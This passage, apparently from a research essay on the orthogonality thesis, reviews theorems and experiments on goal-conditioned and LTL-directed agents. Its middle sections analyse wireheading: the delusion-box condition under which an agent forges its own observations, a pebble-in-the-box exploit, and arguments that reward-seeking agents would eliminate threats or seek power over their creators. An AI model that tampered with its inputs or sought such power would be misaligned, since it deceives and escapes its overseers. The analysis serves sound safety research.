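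The impossibility comes from rare events. Imagine a room with two buttons. One of them opens the way to a good room $h$ with probability $p$ each time the agent presses it, and the other opens a trapdoor to a bad room $q$ with the same probability. The rest of the time nothing happens. There is no way back from either room, and the agent doesn't know which button is which. Until one of the two events has occurred in training, it can only guess. To keep the chance of learning a bad policy down to $\alpha$, the number of trials $N$ must satisfy

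$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\alpha)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For $\alpha=0.1$, this is 161 trials if $p=0.01$, and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. The agent doesn't know how small $p$ is, so no number of trials is enough for every case. A deadline removes the problem. If the run lasts only 100 steps and $p$ is one in a million, the probability that either button has any effect during the run is only about 0.0001, so a wrong guess hardly matters.

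"Eventually reach $h$" and "never reach $q$" are unlearnable in these rooms for the same reason, but agents can learn both if they are given a deadline. The theorem therefore separates goals with a time limit from goals without one, and target-state goals with no time limit are in the same group as maintenance and avoidance goals. In experiments with several published algorithms, Yang and colleagues lowered $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and found that the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

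Other work qualifies the result without refuting it. Some algorithms, several of them older than the theorem, have guarantees because they are given extra information. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) lists several, including one that needs to know which transitions are possible and others that need to know the smallest non-zero transition probability. Yalcinkaya and colleagues proved a PAC guarantee for policies that accept a whole collection of automata, but the guarantee is for discounted rewards, which act as a soft deadline and cause the distortions described above.

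Palasamudram and colleagues instead do without the advance calculation, using an algorithm that proceeds in stages. At stage $k$ it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below $1/2^k$, and it looks for a policy within $1/2^k$ of the best, with a chance of failure of at most $1/2^k$. If the rarest transition has probability 0.01, the assumption is true from stage 7 onwards. If the second-best policy is worse than the best by 0.001, then from stage 10 onwards any policy that close to the best must be optimal. The chances of failure from stage 10 onwards add up to less than 0.002. With probability 1, there is some stage after which the algorithm produces only optimal policies. But it never signals that it has reached that stage, because this would require information that the algorithm doesn't have.

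These theorems are about guarantees that hold in every environment, including ones built to be difficult. The orthogonality thesis requires only that suitable agents exist, and an agent can pursue a goal well even if no one could have guaranteed it beforehand. The results do remove one possible argument against the thesis, the argument that reaching states is learnable in principle and other goals are not.

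### What success at many goals implies about competence

The orthogonality thesis concerns an agent's intelligence as well as its goals, and a related set of proofs is about how much an agent must know to succeed at a range of goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start with simple goals, each requiring that a state or action from a given set occur *now*, *next* or *eventually*. They combine these into sequences, and let an agent choose between alternative sequences. *Goal depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. They have no "always" operator, so the theorem does not cover maintenance or avoidance goals.

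The agent has a *failure rate* of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta=0.1$, for example, the agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time on a goal that a perfect agent would achieve half the time. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and the agent can see which state it is in.

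Their main theorem is that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch what it does can work out how its environment behaves. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and $\hat P$ the estimate obtained from the agent's choices. For depths greater than 1,

$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door that opens on 60 per cent of pushes and swings shut again. The goal is either to beep and then have the door open on at most $k$ of the next ten pushes, or to flash a light and then have it open on more than $k$. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only pick the likelier alternative, and its first action shows which one it picked. For $k=5$, a perfect agent flashes, because the door opens more than five times with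 probability 0.63. For $k=6$, it beeps, because the door opens at most six times with probability 0.62. From the switch at six out of ten, we can infer that the door opens about 60 per cent of the time. The goal has one sub-goal for the first action and two for each push, so its depth is 21.

Depth matters a great deal. For $P=0.5$ and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound gives:

| Goal depth | Largest possible error |
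|---|---|
| 2 | 0.745 |
| 11 | 0.236 |
| 101 | 0.0745 |
| 1,001 | 0.0236 |

The bound is uninformative at depth 2, since someone who always answered 0.5 without looking at the agent would never be wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 101, it is tight enough to imply that any agent that does well on goals that long must have a fairly accurate model of its environment encoded in its policy, however the agent was built or trained.

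Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of eleven amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With questions of depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. At depth 50 the errors were 0.157 and 0.034, and at depth 600 they were only slightly lower, at 0.155 and 0.031. Beyond a certain depth, the method had extracted nearly everything the agents knew. It still worked on average even though all the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents had been built to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, not whether agents designed without one end up with one anyway.

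### The gap at depth one

Most goal-conditioned agents receive goals of depth 1, of the form "eventually reach state $s$". The main theorem gives no useful bound for these goals. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that even a perfect agent for depth-1 goals may have no information about the transition probabilities. However, that theorem covers only goals that the agent must meet at the next step, so it doesn't apply to "eventually reach $s$" either.

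A lemma in the same paper mostly fills the gap by showing that, for any given state in such an environment, there is a policy that reaches it from anywhere with probability 1. Building that policy requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. A robot that chooses its moves at random needs to know even less. In a finite environment where every state can be reached from every other, it will eventually visit all of them with probability 1. So if success only means reaching the target eventually, a robot moving at random has a failure rate of zero for every tile on the grid.

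*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example in which adding one more sub-goal changes this. A robot stands in the middle of a corridor of five positions. A move to the left works with probability $p_L$, a move to the right works with probability $p_R$, and when a move fails the robot stays where it is. At either end, another successful move outwards returns the robot to the middle. The robot can reach the middle with certainty whatever the two probabilities are. But if the goal is to get to either end and then be back in the middle at the *very next* step, the robot has only one attempt to return, which succeeds with probability $p_L$ at the left end and $p_R$ at the right. If these are 0.6 and 0.9, it has to know that moving right is more reliable.

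Cifuentes also extended the main theorem to agents that choose at random but fail less than half the time, and to agents that see only part of their environment. He showed that far fewer goals are enough to recover the model, so the conclusion holds even if an agent isn't good at everything.

In practice, researchers limit the number of moves a robot can make, or penalize each one. On the four-by-four grid, a robot that picks at random among the available moves takes about 45 moves on average to get from (1,1) to (4,4), though six are enough. A robot that reliably does it in six has learned something about the layout. When some routes are less reliable than others, the fastest policy also depends on the probabilities. The agents of Schaul, Andrychowicz and their colleagues were skilled in this sense, and their speed shows that skill. But a report that an agent "can reach any goal" in its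 goal space, with no mention of time, could be true of an agent that knows nothing.

### Rare events and patchy knowledge

Richens and colleagues note that someone with an accurate model of the environment can use it to find good policies for any well-defined objective. This suggests that an agent that succeeds at deep sequences must also have the information needed for maintenance and avoidance goals, such as keeping a condition true or staying away from a state, even if it was never given such a goal. As they also say, the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model. It does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, or could use it for a new kind of goal.

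This route is weak for rare events. For an event with probability 0.01, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error bound is 0.0148, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions while treating the event as impossible. If the event is the bath overflowing, that agent would expect no flood in 100 steps, although the true chance of one is 63 per cent. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 would take goals of depth about 22,000. A small risk at each step often makes little difference to an agent trying to reach some other state, but it can determine whether a long avoidance goal succeeds. Good results on sequences are therefore weaker evidence about avoidance than they might seem.

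The assumption of a single failure rate for all goals is also demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent will do worse on some sufficiently deep goal, at least if it acts on its current state and goal without memory. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible on each of 100 independent sub-goals does only 37 per cent as well as possible on the whole sequence.

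Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on a particular transition, with a failure rate below one half, then its estimate of that transition has an error of at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

For $P=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$ and $n=101$, the bound is about 0.037. Greater depth shrinks only the first term, so with this failure rate the bound never falls below 0.031. The test is also limited because the examiner must already know a transition's true probability, or have a good estimate of it, to certify that the agent understands the transition.

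They demonstrated the method in a maze of 625 cells with agents whose knowledge was incomplete. They put a key and a door where the agent had passed the test, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route, but when the task was to write on the paper, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Both goals involve fetching one thing and taking it to another, so the difference came from the agent's knowledge of those parts of the maze. This matters when comparing kinds of goal, because an agent that reaches tiles well may do badly at avoiding them only because the avoidance task happened to depend on transitions it had seldom seen.

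### How narrow goals leave intelligence untested

The orthogonality thesis is about pairs of goals and levels of intelligence. Goal-conditioned agents are usually criticized for covering too few goals, but the results on goal depth suggest that they may also cover too few levels of intelligence. If an agent is scored only on whether it eventually reaches a tile, a random walker and an excellent planner both score 100 per cent. The gap between an agent's score and the best possible score, which was the measure for the claim that no goal adds extra difficulty, is therefore zero for both. Such an experiment cannot show that a highly intelligent agent can have the goal, because an agent with no intelligence would get the same result.

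A brilliant agent can have a trivial final goal, but evidence of its brilliance must then come from something other than its success at that goal. Adding a time limit makes success slightly better evidence. Deep sequences make it better still, because no agent can do well on them without an accurate model of its surroundings.

Defenders of the thesis can also use these proofs. The method recovers a table of transition probabilities from an agent, and this table contains no goals. Two agents that excel at different sets of deep goals in the same environment must both have encoded roughly the same table, so at least this part of competence does not vary with the agent's goals. An opponent can reply that the proofs assume what is at issue, because they begin with an agent that already accepts a very wide range of goals. They show what such an agent must know, but not how anyone would train one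 whose goals include keeping things as they are.

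## Goals defined on what the agent observes

The proofs about target states and sequences mostly assume that the agent can tell which state it is in. A robot with a camera often can't, and the program that scores it may not be able to either. In most goal-conditioned agents, this program checks how closely the latest sensor readings match the goal, which is an image or a list of numbers. The goal is therefore defined on observations, even if the person who chose it was thinking about the world.

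Arbital's *Environmental goals* illustrates the difference with a robot that is supposed to put one apricot on a plate. The robot might receive a video of the room and a reward signal that a human observer sends by pressing a button. Training shapes the robot's behaviour around these inputs, but the person who wants the job done cares whether the apricot is on the plate.

On the grid, the robot's reading is its tile, so the difference doesn't arise. Simulated tasks such as pushing a box are similar, since the simulator can give the box's exact position. With physical robots, researchers have to measure success, and Lin and colleagues list some of the methods: fixing a motion sensor to a door handle, attaching motion-capture markers to objects, standing objects on scales, or having a second robot arm hold them so that its grip gives their position. Extra sensors make the measurement more reliable,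 but researchers are still defining success by the sensor readings.

The extra sensors don't have to belong to the robot. Bowling and colleagues distinguish "subjective" goals, which concern the agent's own observations, from "objective" goals, which concern the observations of a designer, who may see more than the agent does. A designer who sees more can reward an agent for something the agent can't see. But the designer's observations are limited too, so even an "objective" goal can fail to be an environment goal.

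### Eight states and four pictures

Suppose a room contains a lamp and a closed box. The lamp is on or off, the box is on the table or on the shelf, and a diamond is either in the box or nowhere in the room. That makes eight world states. A robot's camera shows the lamp and the box but can't see inside the box, so each of the four possible pictures fits two states, one with the diamond and one without.

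The eight states give $2^8-1=255$ non-empty target sets. Choosing a picture includes both of its states in the target set, so a user who can specify a target only by choosing one or more of the four pictures can specify $2^4-1=15$ of these sets.

| Goal | World states that satisfy it | Can a user state it in pictures? |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on | 4 | Yes, with two pictures |
| The box is on the table and the lamp is off | 2 | Yes, with one picture |
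| The diamond is in the box | 4 | No |
| The box is on the table with the diamond in it | 2 | No |

The proportion depends on how finely the designer describes the room. If the description also covers whether the underside of the box has a scratch, there are 16 states and 65,535 target sets, but still only 15 of those sets correspond to pictures. Losing the goals about diamonds is more serious than losing the goals about the scratch, because people care about diamonds and are unlikely to care about the scratch.

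### What a record of past observations can recover

The robot may be able to do better with a record of everything it has observed and done. Whether this helps depends on the box. Let $s$ and $s'$ be two states that produce the same picture. No goal about observations can separate them, however long the record, if

$$P(o_1,\dots,o_n\mid a_1,\dots,a_n,s)=P(o_1,\dots,o_n\mid a_1,\dots,a_n,s')$$

for every sequence of actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and every sequence of observations $o_1,\dots,o_n$. This is the robot's position if the box is welded shut and weighing it, shaking it or X-raying it gives the same result with or without the diamond. The distinction is then lost for good.

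If the robot can lift the lid, its record of observations can again capture the distinction. Whether it looks inside and sees the diamond or sees nothing, the final picture is the same once the lid is closed, but the two histories differ. If nothing moves unseen, one look identifies which of the eight states the room is in, so a user can state all 255 target sets as goals about the record. The automata that track progress through a sequence could also store what the robot saw.

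"Have seen the diamond in the box" is still a different goal from "the diamond is in the box". A box that nobody has opened may contain the diamond, and a thief may empty a box that the robot has checked. If the risk of theft is 1 per cent per step, the probability that the diamond is still there 50 steps after the check is $0.99^{50}\approx0.605$. A robot with the first goal would be finished once it saw the diamond, while a robot with the second would have a reason to look again or lock the door.

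Indirect evidence restores the distinction only in part. Suppose the robot can't open the box but can shake it, and that the box rattles on 80 per cent of shakes with the diamond inside and on 30 per cent without it. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, three rattles in a row make the probability of a diamond

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3+0.3^3}\approx0.95$$

A designer might therefore use three rattles as the test of success. The robot could then pass more often by dropping a pebble into the box, if the lid had a slot.

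### False successes in training

Lin and colleagues studied how mistaken rewards affect learning. A robot arm had to bring its tip to a target point, and the true reward was positive whenever the tip was within a small distance of it. In some runs, the researchers recorded failures as successes with a fixed probability, and in others they recorded successes as failures. The arm could still learn the task when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded. False successes did much more damage, and performance fell sharply as they became more common.

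A made-up example shows why the two errors differ. Suppose that early in training, 1 per cent of the arm's positions are true successes, so 1,000 positions include 10. If 5 per cent of failures earn a reward by mistake, there are also about 50 false rewards, and about five in six rewards are for being in the wrong place. If half the true successes go unrewarded instead, there are only five rewards, all of them correct.

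This is why Lin and colleagues reward their robot only when its observation exactly matches the goal observation. Two camera images are almost never identical, so the robot would learn nothing without hindsight relabelling, which replaces the original goal with an observation the robot went on to make. They use the next observation in 45 per cent of the training samples, which guarantees a match, and a later observation from the same run in another 45 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent keep the original goal. They report results comparable to a version that had access to the true state. Training on images can therefore produce an agent that also reaches the target state itself, when the camera shows everything that matters.

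The guarantee against false successes assumes that each observation comes from only one state. The closed box breaks this assumption. If half of all boxes contain a diamond and the robot cannot affect which ones do, a robot that reproduces the picture "box on table, lamp off" every time scores 100 per cent by the camera, but the diamond is on the table only 50 per cent of the time. The mistakes in the experiment with the arm were also random, so the arm could not reliably cause them. Systematic mistakes are worse. Lin and colleagues warn that a learned measure of image similarity may be wrong for some images, and that an agent can exploit the errors.

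### Agents that can write their own readings

The theory of such exploits mostly concerns AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. No computer could run it. AIXI-tl is a version with limits on computing time and program length. Both agents receive the reward as part of their input.

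Writers disagree about what AIXI implies for the orthogonality thesis. *General purpose intelligence* cites it as a theoretical example of how a superintelligent agent could have an essentially arbitrary goal. Yudkowsky remarks on Arbital that AIXI-tl can care only about its sense data. He adds that a designer could not easily rework it to care about creating huge diamonds in the environment. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* states that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks", because it eventually takes control of its own reward.

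These claims differ partly over what it means to give an agent a goal. A designer can offer AIXI a reward for any task whose completion somebody can detect, and AIXI will work on the task as long as that is the best way to get the reward. But the task is then a means to the reward and not a final goal.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau examined what happens when an agent has a "delusion box", a hypothetical device that lets it replace its incoming observations with any others it chooses. Their goal-seeking agent resembles a goal-conditioned one. Its utility is 1 at the moment its observations satisfy the goal and 0 at all other times, and each step of delay halves the value of success.

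Suppose the quickest real route to the goal takes $l$ steps, while a forged sequence of observations that satisfies the goal takes only $k$. Without the delusion box, the agent can expect a value of at most $2^{-l}$. If it believes with probability $p$ that it has a working delusion box, trying to use it is worth at least $p\,2^{-k}$. The agent will therefore forge its observations once

$$p>2^{\,k-l}$$

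If the grid robot were such an agent, six moves from (4,4) and one step from a forged reading of "(4,4)", it would try forgery even if it thought the chance of success was only 1 in 32. For a destination 20 moves away, a chance of about 1 in 500,000 would be enough. The agent needs less confidence that forgery will work when the real task is harder.

Ring and Orseau argue that agents which seek reward or correct predictions would use the device too. A reward-seeker that averages 0.5 without the device, out of a maximum of 1, would start using it by the time its belief in the device passed two thirds. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, because forged observations teach it little about the environment. Ring and Orseau support most of this with argument rather than complete proof, and they assume an extremely capable agent that has explored enough to discover the device.

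A goal-seeking agent that forges its observations has succeeded by its own standard. It is a fair example of high intelligence combined with the goal of receiving certain observations, but it would be wrong to describe its goal as being on tile (4,4).

### Utility computed on a model of the world

People also learn about the world only through their senses, yet most of them do not try to deceive themselves about the things they care about. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, uses his own dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares whether they are happy and would avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they were. A film on television changes what he observes, but he knows it is make-believe and does not revise his picture of the real world.

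He proposes that artificial agents should work in a similar way. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then computes utility from the states in the model. Write $h$ for the history so far, $q$ for the learned model, and $z$ for a possible sequence of the model's hidden states. The utility of the history is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

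The agent can't observe $z$, so it takes an average over the possibilities.

In his main example, the environment has three yes/no variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, the new $r$ is the old $s$ and the new $v$ is the old $r$. The new $s$ is "yes" if exactly one of the old $r$ and $v$ was "yes", except that the result is reversed 1 per cent of the time. The agent has sensors for $s$ and $v$ but not for $r$. It earns a utility of 1 whenever its action matches $r$, and it has a switch that lets it replace both sensor readings with values it chooses.

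If the agent keeps the switch off, it always knows $r$, because $r$ is whatever $s$ was one step earlier. If it forges a single reading, it has to work out $s$ from the rules, and its next guess at $r$ is right 99 per cent of the time. After 70 forged readings in a row, the next guess is right only about 72 per cent of the time. Of the 70 possible reversals, 40 affect the answer, and the guess is right if an even number of those happened, which has probability $\tfrac12(1+0.98^{40})$. Forging readings can only lower the agent's utility, so it keeps the switch off.

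This utility is still a function of the history. It differs from the utility of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent because the history now includes the agent's own actions, and the model accounts for how those actions affected the sensors. A reading that the agent itself wrote carries no information about $r$.

Hibbard describes several limits. He demonstrates the idea with examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. If nothing in the environment is random, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and no longer gains anything by observing. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned the model that the goal refers to. In the example, the description "the variable that the sensors do not show" works because there is exactly one such variable. With two it would be ambiguous, and with none the agent would have nothing to pursue. An inaccurate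 model can also do more immediate harm than self-deception. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI itself beyond rewards, so that it can maximize any continuous utility function of the whole history of actions and observations. A utility function is continuous if a long enough opening stretch of a history determines the history's utility to within any chosen margin. "Reach (4,4) within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "Reach (4,4) eventually" does not, because a robot that has not arrived after a million steps may still arrive later.

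Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy always exists under this condition. Without it, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ earns $1-1/t$. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that never presses the button earns nothing.

Their extension answers part of Yudkowsky's remark. An AIXI-like agent can have goals about the order of events, or about whether it saw a diamond before it closed the lid, and the designer can choose any utility function within the class. But the utility function takes only actions and observations. To express a goal about diamonds, someone would have to write down how strongly every possible history indicates that there are diamonds. Hibbard's agent computes something like this, but only once it has a model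 and a way of finding the diamonds in it.

### When the terms of a goal lose their meaning

A goal that refers to a model can also stop making sense when the model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designer defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, in which case the agent can no longer use the old definition to tell which states are good.

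Even a destination can run into this problem. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand in the one at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. To carry the goal over, de Blanc had a program search for a translation between the two models. A good translation lets each model predict, as accurately as possible, the movements and sensor readings that the other predicts. The best of ten runs gave this result:

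| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The old goal now gives a value of 1 to cell 5 and 0 to the rest, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in old cell 2, new cell 2 would have a value of 1 and new cell 3 about 0.5, which is harder to interpret. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is a first attempt, and it would need too much computation for large models.

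Observation-based goals avoid this problem. "See the right-hand end of the corridor" means the same thing whether the corridor has four cells or five, because the set of possible sensor readings does not change. This helps an engineer who wants a goal to stay fixed while the agent learns. But de Blanc finds such goals unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

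The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the difficulty more generally in *The Pointers Problem*. People value things such as trees, cars and the happiness of others, all of which they infer from sense data. They want other people, including those they will never meet, to actually be happy, and would not settle for just believing it. Yet "tree" and "happiness" are parts of a person's model of the world, and the problem is to say what in the world, if anything, each part refers to. "Tree" probably refers to something, because trees form a pattern that an alien with a very different model could also recognize and use for prediction. "Ghost" probably refers to nothing, so although someone can want ghosts to be happy, no state of the world would satisfy that desire.

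Training on human judgements does not avoid this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks the worlds where mass graves appear on the news low, but does not notice killings that the news does not show. The AI may conclude that the person prefers massacres to stay out of the news.

A commenter on the post thought that people should not try to settle such questions with a general rule for matching one model to another. People often discover that something they valued does not exist, and they have views about what to do next, so the commenter thought an AI should learn how people would want it to handle these cases. If so, an environment goal does not have to be fully defined in advance, but the agent needs some further goal or procedure for interpreting it.

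### The argument from sensory goals

A critic of the orthogonality thesis can object that Bostrom's examples of final goals are mostly about the world, not about what an agent observes. If every goal-conditioned agent tries to match its observations to a target observation, then even perfect success with images of paperclips would be no evidence that an agent can care about paperclips.

The limits of AIXI-tl do not refute a thesis about all possible designs, but the thesis's defender still needs an example of an agent with goals about the world. Hibbard's agent is a very small example. Its goal concerns a variable that no sensor measures, and it does not forge its readings when it could. People are a better example. Hibbard cares about dogs he cannot see, and Wentworth cares about strangers he will never meet, though both men have only their senses to go on. An agent that gets all its information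 from sensors can therefore have goals about more than its sensors. But the human examples cannot show that such goals can be arbitrary, or that they can go with intelligence far above the human level.

Training an agent on sensor readings also doesn't determine which goal it learns. Suppose that in every training run, the camera image matches the photograph of a tidy bedroom exactly when the bedroom is tidy. A robot that pursues the match and a robot that pursues tidiness then earn the same rewards, so training doesn't favor either goal. Researchers who train on images may therefore have already produced some agents with environment goals. To find out, they would have to test the agents where the image can match without the room being tidy, for example by leaving space under the bed for dirty clothes or by giving the robot a copy of the photograph to hold up to its camera. Similarly, an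 agent whose designer rewarded it for the true state of the room might have learned to pursue the image.

Sensory goals can still require large changes to the world. A robot that cannot tamper with its camera has to tidy the room to get the right picture. Tampering can also take a lot of work if something might interrupt it. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can overwrite an agent's code. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because it receives the maximum reward as long as its code is intact. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to deceive itself, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Wyeth and Hutter likewise think AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

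Goals defined on what the agent observes may be enough for arguments about risk, since an agent can do serious harm to protect a sensor reading. They give less support to the claim that almost any final goal is possible. One agent might take over a building to protect the image on a screen, and another to protect a diamond. They could behave the same way for years, but only the agent that guards the diamond for its own sake has a final goal about diamonds.

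Yudkowsky attributes to Paul Christiano the possibility that only some goals stay stable in powerful systems. The reason Yudkowsky gives is that a system that keeps retraining parts of itself needs a way to check that the new parts still serve its goal. The system can compute this if its goal is a direct function of sense data, but if the goal is about diamonds in closed boxes, it has to rely on a model that may itself be changing. Such a system might therefore be able to adequately supervise only goals about sense data. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano did not consider this the most likely outcome.

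Hibbard seems to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that under some usual assumptions, an agent that could modify its utility function would choose not to. But an agent that wants to keep its goal can still fail to if it cannot reliably check whether its retrained parts serve that goal. If Christiano's possibility is true, agents with environment goals could still exist among possible designs, but developers might be unable to build powerful ones that keep those goals.

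## Experiments with agents trained on more than target states

Goals about order, maintenance and avoidance can often be rewritten as target states, but the proofs of this don't show how well a trained agent handles such goals. Since 2021, researchers have trained single policies that accept these goals as inputs and tested them on goals not in the training set. Scores fall on some of these goals, but they don't fall steadily as the goals become less like target states. Good agents do only slightly worse when they must visit many places in a fixed order, while some agents do much worse when they must stay in one place or obey long-lasting prohibitions.

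An agent may score low because the goal is hard for any agent, because the training included too few similar goals, or because the agent's design is unsuitable. Researchers seldom know the best possible score, but it is at least as high as the best score any agent has achieved. If one agent satisfies a goal in 95 per cent of runs and another in 13 per cent, the difficulty of the goal can explain at most 5 of the 87 percentage points by which the second agent falls short.

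### How a formula becomes an input

Most of the experiments use two simulated worlds. LetterWorld is a seven-by-seven grid with twelve letters, each on two randomly chosen squares. The agent sees the whole grid and moves one square at a time. In ZoneEnv, a robot with distance sensors steers around a walled area containing circular zones of several colours. The goals are LTL formulas about which letters or colours to visit and which to avoid.

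*LTL2Action* (2021), by Pashootan Vaezipoor and colleagues, describes an early agent of this kind. A neural network encodes the formula's syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together, and passes the result to the policy. After every step, a procedure called *progression* rewrites the formula to contain only what remains to be done. For example, once the agent has visited A, "visit A, then B" becomes "visit B". The agent earns a reward when nothing remains, so this method cannot handle goals that cannot be completed in a finite number of steps.

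Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, convert the formula into an automaton and list the ways of satisfying it. Each way is a sequence of steps, and each step has something to reach and something to avoid in the meantime. The goal of visiting A and then B while keeping off C becomes:

1. reach A, avoid C;
2. reach B, avoid C.

A recurrent network, which processes a list one item at a time, turns the sequence into a vector for the policy. It starts with the last step and works backwards, so that the most urgent step has the most influence. During training, the agent receives random sequences instead of formulas. It gets a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something forbidden. If a formula can be satisfied in several ways, the agent uses its value function to choose the most promising one.

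GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method by Qiu and colleagues, is closer to an ordinary goal-conditioned agent. Its policy learns to reach one named place at a time, and a separate planner chooses the order. It therefore shows how much a policy trained to reach single places can accomplish when a planner keeps track of the sequence.

### Long sequences and things to avoid

Jackermeier and Abate trained all three agents for 15 million steps and tested them on formulas more complicated than anything in their training. On five such formulas in LetterWorld, DeepLTL succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of runs, GCRL-LTL in 82 to 100 per cent and LTL2Action in 41 to 79 per cent. Another test examined order and avoidance separately. One set of goals listed twelve letters to visit in order, and the other listed six, with a different letter to avoid before each. DeepLTL's training sequences in LetterWorld had at most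 three steps.

| Agent | Twelve letters in order | Six letters in order, with avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 89% | 13% |
| GCRL-LTL | 93% | 62% |
| DeepLTL | 98% | 95% |

The sequences with avoidance are half as long, so the drop for the first two agents is larger than it looks. If every step of a sequence had the same independent chance of success, LTL2Action's chance per step would be 99 per cent without avoidance ($0.89^{1/12}$) and 71 per cent with it ($0.13^{1/6}$). DeepLTL's would be 99.8 and 99.1 per cent. DeepLTL's small drop shows that little of the other agents' loss comes from the goals themselves. LTL2Action's training formulas included avoidance, so lack of practice does not explain its loss.

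GCRL-LTL struggles partly because of how it plans. In one ZoneEnv layout, the robot had to reach either green or yellow without touching blue, and then go to magenta. Yellow was the safer choice, but GCRL-LTL's planner ignored the ban on touching blue when it chose a route, and tended to send the robot to green. GCRL-LTL succeeded in 9.2 per cent of runs, compared with 50.2 per cent for LTL2Action and 79.6 per cent for DeepLTL.

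A complicated formula can be easier to satisfy than a simple one. DeepLTL had a 98 per cent success rate on a formula whose automaton had 656 states, but only 82 per cent on the much simpler goal of avoiding five letters until it reached a sixth, and then going to a seventh. The five forbidden letters occupy 10 of the 49 squares, so the agent often has to go round them. Some of the failures may be unavoidable because the letters are placed at random, but no agent's score on this goal shows how many.

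The agent can also pursue goals that LTL cannot express. One goal was for the robot to reach blue after an even number of visits to green, and yellow after an even number of visits to magenta. An automaton can represent this goal by tracking whether the number of visits is odd or even, and DeepLTL achieved it in 96 per cent of runs.

### Patrolling and staying put

Some endless goals are closer to target states than others. A patrol, such as visiting blue and green alternately for ever, consists of one destination after another. Staying in blue for ever is a maintenance goal. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *Jaxolotl*, tested both kinds, along with finite goals. They rewrote six methods in a single code base, so that differences between the original programs would not affect the results, and trained each method ten times. These are some of their results in ZoneEnv:

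| Agent | Finite goals: success | Patrols: circuits completed | Staying: cycles completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | 93% | 5.7 | 30 |
| DeepLTL | 92% | 3.0 | 540 |
| StructLTL | 95% | 3.7 | 573 |

StructLTL, introduced in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026), also gives its policy a sequence of steps, but each step is a logical formula. In the last column, a cycle is roughly one time step spent in the right zone.

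GCRL-LTL completed the most patrols of these three agents and was by far the worst at staying put. This fits the earlier argument that a policy for reaching a set of states need not be good at staying there. DeepLTL's training in ZoneEnv included practice at staying, through sequences such as "reach green, avoid everything that is not green". However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because DeepLTL and StructLTL also explicitly represent the moment at which the agent commits to staying, and GCRL-LTL does not. In Jackermeier and Abate's earlier test, which approximated that moment for GCRL-LTL by its first entry into the zone, the gap was much smaller. DeepLTL stayed in blue for 563 steps on average, and GCRL-LTL for 266.

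### Prohibitions without an end

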